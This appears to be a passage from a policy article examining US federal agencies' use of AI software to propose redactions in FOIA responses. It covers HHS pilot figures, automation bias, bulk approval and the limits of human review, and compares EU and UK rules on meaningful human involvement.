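The Post found the plan in documents on GitHub, a code-sharing website. FedScoop reports that the White House budget office publishes the federal inventory of AI uses there, so the documents were probably part of it. FedScoop's article on FOIA quotes a DHS inventory entry for a tool to "streamline the identification and redaction of sensitive content". The article does not link the entry to CBP or Google, though the purpose matches. DHS listed the tool as "pre-deployment", which *Glossary*, a page on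 an independent website about the inventory, defines as still under development or testing. DHS also rated it "not-high impact", so it is not subject to the risk management requirements for AI that could significantly affect people's rights, safety or civil liberties.

Yet a FOIA reply can affect someone's rights. Suppose a lawyer whose client is facing deportation asks for CBP's record of how officers questioned him at an airport. According to one sentence in the record, he asked for an interpreter and none was available. If the software recommends redacting this sentence as a law enforcement technique and the reviewer agrees, the lawyer may lose her best evidence.

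DHS may have reasoned that the software only advises the reviewer, who makes the decision. Just Security, an online publication on national security law, saw signs of this reasoning in an earlier inventory, in which DHS appeared to treat many tools as not affecting rights if a person reviewed their output. If DHS reasoned the same way here, it exempted the tool from stricter checks because a person would review its output, before anyone had shown how many of the tool's mistakes reviewers catch.

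Neither Engadget nor FedScoop mentions a published accuracy test or an override rate (the share of suggestions that reviewers reject). A FOIA request for these figures might not produce them. FedScoop reports that CBP blacked out almost all of the documentation for two other AI models, including one model's performance. CBP cited exemptions for law enforcement techniques, which would be harder to justify for office software.

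CBP's FOIA staff already have software, RelativityOne, that helps to select documents. DHS's inventory (2025) describes it as a way to make document review more efficient in lawsuits, FOIA requests and similar work. A 2024 privacy analysis quoted by FedScoop describes a feature that "learns" from reviewers' decisions and can then "independently" tag documents as relevant or not. A wrong tag can keep a whole document out of the release. Patrick Eddington of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objected that the inventory omits the capability most likely to trigger a high-impact review.

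### What other agencies have reported

*Trump Admin Is Reportedly Giving FOIA Requests an AI Makeover* (Yildirim, 2026) and Engadget summarise what the Post found at other departments. The US National Archives (NARA) lists another pilot in its AI inventory.

| Agency | Tool | Reported use |
|---|---|---|
| Customs and Border Protection | Google AI tools | Recommending redactions in FOIA documents |
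| Health and Human Services | FRED, which the department is developing with an unnamed contractor | Redaction, of a kind not specified |
| Interior | Microsoft tools | Redacting possible attorney–client information |
| Justice | aiWARE, from the company Veritone | Redacting video |
| National Archives | A FOIA "discovery" pilot | Finding relevant records and redacting sensitive data |

These tasks differ in difficulty. Blurring a face in a video requires finding it in every frame, while identifying legal advice requires determining who wrote to whom and why, because the same sentence may be privileged in an email to a lawyer but not in one to a supplier. The Justice Department also has redaction tools at the FBI, which FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement, FBI Doubles AI Applications* lists among the bureau's low-impact uses of AI.

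The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) has published the most detail, in its *SI FOIA Pilot Overview*. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI. HHS announced the pilot on 24 November 2026, according to MeriTalk's *HHS Launches Searchable Records Portal, Tests AI for FOIA Reviews*. The system searches for records, identifies duplicates, helps judge which records a request covers, and proposes redactions with a reason for each. The overview does not say whether this system is FRED.

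In one test, the system processed 13,089 pages in 8 hours and 4 minutes and applied 148,813 redactions, or about 11 per page. HHS says that human analysts review and approve every suggestion. At five seconds each, this would take about 207 hours, or 26 eight-hour days, not counting the time to read text the software had left unmarked. HHS compares one day of software time with many days of manual review, but it leaves out the time for human approval. If the analysts spend far fewer hours than this in total, they cannot be considering the suggestions one at a time.

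HHS also reports an error rate below 5% but doesn't define it. If this is the share of redactions that were wrong, the test could have included up to about 7,400 unnecessary redactions. If it is the share of sensitive details that the software missed, up to about 7,800 could have stayed visible, assuming that all the redactions it made were correct. If it is the share of pages with at least one error, up to about 650 pages could have contained errors. An agency deciding whether to trust the tool would need to know which definition HHS used.

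HHS's most reassuring claim is that no name, personal address or identifying number was left unredacted "in the pages manually reviewed", but HHS does not say how many pages that was. If reviewers had checked 100 random pages and recognised every exposed detail, the 95% upper bound would be about 390 pages with exposed details among the 13,089. With 1,000 pages checked, it would be about 39. The claim also covers only missed redactions, so a program that blacked out every word would pass the same check. HHS gives no figure for needless redactions and no override rate.

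Using software may also reduce the number of people who review a file. HHS says the software speeds up the first level of review and gives analysts more time for difficult judgements at the second. An office that replaced its first reviewer with software would still have two levels of review, but only one person would look at the file. If that person could also send the reply, the office would no longer have separation of duties.

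### Why agencies want the software

Agencies received a record 1.7 million FOIA requests in fiscal year 2025, according to the FOIA Advisory Committee's *Final Report and Recommendations* (2026). The committee, made up of federal FOIA staff and people from outside government, advises the National Archives. It cites a study of 25 departments and agencies in which FOIA staffing fell by 16% while backlogs grew by 27%. The Department of Education lost 54% of its FOIA staff. At DHS, pending requests rose from 221,068 to 245,572 over the year, even though the department processed almost as many as it received.

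Delay can do as much harm as redaction. If a lawyer receives the full record of her client's interview after he has been deported, what it says about the interpreter comes too late to help him. A tool that delivered the record in time, but with two needless redactions, might serve her better than a careful officer who took a year.

The volume of records is also growing. Baron and Wilczek (2026) note that agencies have had to manage and preserve new records electronically since June 2024, and they expect a surge in electronic records reaching the National Archives from 2039. The University of Maryland reports that Jason Baron, a professor there, told NBC News that the problem "is simply unsolvable without AI". He was talking mainly about searching hundreds of millions of records, where the case for software is stronger than it is for redaction. The University of Maryland's *The Case For Applying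 AI to FOIA Processing* is more tentative about redaction, predicting that AI tools may soon do a good job of separating at least some kinds of exempt text from the rest.

Software could also make redactions more consistent by applying one decision to every copy of an email, which the hundreds of people who reviewed the Epstein files could not reliably do. But it would also apply a wrong decision to every copy. Requesters might then lose an accidental safeguard of inconsistent human review, in which one reviewer leaves visible what another has needlessly hidden.

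The FOIA Advisory Committee wrote in its July 2026 final draft that FOIA staff "are drowning". Three of its 11 recommendations concern resources, including requests that Congress fund FOIA offices well enough to answer requests on time and that agencies match their staff and technology to their workload. None of the recommendations sets rules for AI redaction, such as a required accuracy test or a limit on bulk approval. An earlier committee had urged the National Archives to help foster the use of AI in FOIA work.

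Staff shortages make AI attractive but also weaken the human check on it. FedScoop reports that more than 600 FOIA specialists have left the federal government since the start of the second Trump administration, nearly 100 of them from DHS. Abigail Kunkler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, argues that the remaining staff can't check an AI's work as carefully because there are fewer of them and managers are pressing them to be efficient.

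### How the screen shapes the review

Agencies that have a person review every AI suggestion may still give that person very different jobs. MITRE's *Searching for Solutions* describes a FOIA tool that highlights passages likely to be exempt and lets the analyst choose whether to redact them. Software from Hyperscience shows suggested redactions to a reviewer, who can confirm or remove them or add others. Feith's software displays an exemption code, a confidence score and a written reason beside each suggestion, which the reviewer can accept, edit or reject. According to Feith, it can also redact search terms, phone numbers and other patterns in bulk.

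**Bulk decisions** work well only when every item in a group needs the same answer. If a private citizen's phone number appears 200 times, one decision can cover every instance. But suppose a tool marks 600 names in emails about a contract for border cameras. Most belong to junior staff and members of the public, but 30 are mentions of the senior official who approved the contract, whose name the agency should release. A reviewer who clicks "accept all names" redacts his name all 30 times. If the tool grouped the marks by person, the reviewer would see his name once and could release all 30 mentions with one click.

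A log may not show how a reviewer accepted the redactions. Feith says its software records the user, action, time and reasoning for each one. In such a log, one click could create 600 entries under the reviewer's name, and an auditor might have to work this out from their identical times. A better log would record whether the reviewer accepted each redaction individually or as part of a group.

**Confidence scores** can direct a reviewer to the suggestions most likely to be wrong. Suppose the software makes 1,000 suggestions and scores 900 of them at 98% and the other 100 at 60%. If the scores are accurate, about 18 of the first group and 40 of the second are wrong. A reviewer who checks only the 100 doubtful suggestions, a tenth of the total, can find at most about 40 of the 58 errors. If the 98% scores are too high, the 900 suggestions she skips will contain more than 18 errors.

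A score also needs a clear meaning. Software may rate "Maria Ortiz" as 99% likely to be a name without assessing whether the agency may withhold it. Scores appear only beside text the software has marked, so the reviewer gets no warning about a nickname it has missed.

Written reasons can save the reviewer from guessing why the software marked a sentence, but they can also make a wrong suggestion more persuasive. In the lawyer's case, the software might explain that the sentence about the interpreter reveals how officers conduct interviews, and cite a court decision that protects interview methods. To reject the suggestion, the reviewer would have to recognise that the sentence records something that went wrong and reveals no method. She might find this easier if the software also gave the best argument for releasing the sentence.

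A reviewer cannot find errors in text that the screen leaves out. If the screen jumps from one suggested redaction to the next, she can reject needless redactions but will not see a name left exposed in the text between them. If it shows whole pages with solid black boxes, she can find the exposed name but cannot judge whether the words under the boxes should be redacted. To check for both errors, she needs the whole page with transparent marks and enough time to read it. Even then, the experiments on reviewers suggest that she will look less closely at unmarked text when the software is usually right.

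### What the requester cannot see

FOIA requires an agency to release any "reasonably segregable portion" of a record after deleting the exempt parts, so one protected name does not justify withholding a whole page. Since 2016, an agency can use most exemptions only if it reasonably foresees that disclosure would harm an interest the exemption protects, or if another law forbids disclosure. The agency must normally mark each deletion and show which exemption it used.

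These duties fall on the agency, and the law does not specify how a reviewer must use software to meet them. But they require more than recognising a type of word. For a name, the reviewer may have to weigh the person's privacy against the public's interest in knowing what the government did. Hyperscience's software assigns exemption codes by the type of item it finds, using settings the agency can change. A rule that gives every name the same code cannot distinguish the official who approved the contract from a traveller whose bag an officer searched.

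Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union told FedScoop that AI might help find documents but is not ready for redaction, which he called a legal question "with significant nuance". Kunkler argued that agencies already redact too much and that AI trained on their past responses will do the same. Software that follows written instructions instead would not necessarily copy this pattern, but it could still start to redact too much if the agency later trained it on suggestions that staff had accepted without much thought.

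Reviewers also have more reason to fear blame for exposing a name than for making an unnecessary redaction. The requester sees only a black box and a code such as "(b)(7)(E)", and cannot tell whether the code is justified. David Cullier, a FOIA expert at the University of Florida, warned that AI could become "a very powerful tool for secrecy", according to Yildirim. This could happen unintentionally if software made it quicker to accept a redaction than to question it.

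A requester who suspects a mistake has at least 90 days to appeal to the agency. An appeals officer can then read the redacted text, preferably before seeing the software's reason for redacting it. But requesters have to decide whether to appeal without seeing that text, so any random recheck should include redactions that nobody has challenged.

If the appeal fails, the requester can sue. The judge considers the question anew, and the agency has to justify withholding the text. The judge can read the original privately, but judges often rely on sworn statements and a Vaughn index, a list that describes each withheld passage and explains why it is exempt. Feith advertises that with its software "the Vaughn index builds itself". If the same program proposes the redaction and drafts the justification, the index gives the judge little independent evidence unless someone at the agency has compared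 the index with the record.

Suing is also slow and expensive. The FOIA Advisory Committee found that requesters lacked effective remedies short of a lawsuit. It proposed a specialised FOIA court to settle disputes faster and more cheaply, and asked Congress to reaffirm that judges should decide these cases afresh. The leading cause of FOIA lawsuits is late replies, not excessive redactions. If AI helped agencies reply faster, lawsuits might fall even if redactions got worse, so a fall in litigation would not show that the software was redacting well.

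### Whether European rules on human review apply

European law is more detailed on what counts as human involvement in an automated decision, but few of its rules fit redaction neatly, and they do not generally govern how a US agency answers FOIA requests.

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions include decisions that a law authorises with suitable safeguards. A human signature does not always take a decision outside Article 22. In the SCHUFA case (C-634/21, December 2023), a bank had refused a woman credit after a German credit agency sent it a score for how likely she was to repay a loan. The EU's Court of Justice held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly"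 on it. Otherwise the agency could say that it had decided nothing, and the bank could not explain a score it had not calculated.

An office that accepts nearly every suggested redaction also draws strongly on a machine's output. But unlike the credit score, a suggested redaction is a judgement about a piece of text rather than a person. The same office usually runs the software and answers for the result, so the gap in protection that worried the court is smaller. And Article 22 is unlikely to help a journalist who asks for emails about border cameras, because although the redactions affect her, the software has not used her personal data to choose them.

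It fits better when someone requests her own data. Suppose an office answers a request like Janet Pryce's by accepting all the software's suggestions with one click. The software has processed her data, and its suggestions determine how much of that data she receives. A court might find that redacting an email about plans to dismiss her significantly affects her, but it is unlikely to find that redacting a colleague's phone number does.

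The UK changed its version of the rule in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, and the new provisions took effect in February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate someone. This factor helps little with redaction, because software can look for names and phone numbers without evaluating anyone. The Act lets the government say more in regulations about what counts as meaningful.

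Approving hundreds of suggested redactions with one click would be hard to defend as meaningful human involvement, but reading each passage with the power and time to reject the suggestion would be much easier to defend. If the involvement is not meaningful and the decision significantly affects someone, the organisation must tell her about it and let her comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. UK law permits many such decisions with these safeguards, but restricts those that use sensitive data such as health records.

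Neither version of the rule protects Pryce's sick colleague very well. If both the software and the reviewer miss a mention of his illness, the harm to him may be serious, but it is not clear that anyone has made a decision about him. The duty to keep personal data secure, which the UK regulator enforced against the Northern Ireland police, fits his case better.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk AI system can understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse its output. This article is unlikely to cover redaction tools. The listed high-risk uses include some in law enforcement, migration and public benefits, but not redacting records for release, and the Act's introductory text gives anonymising court documents as an example of ancillary work that is not high-risk. The duties for the listed uses were due to apply from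 August 2026, but an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027.

Article 14 also contains a two-person rule. If a high-risk AI system identifies someone remotely from biometric data, such as matching a face in a crowd to a database, nobody may act on the match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. A second signature alone is not enough. The rule suits face matches because both people can answer the same narrow question about whether two images show the same person. Applying it to the 148,813 redactions in the HHS test would require each person to make that many separate judgements. Even for face matches, EU or national law can waive the rule as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.
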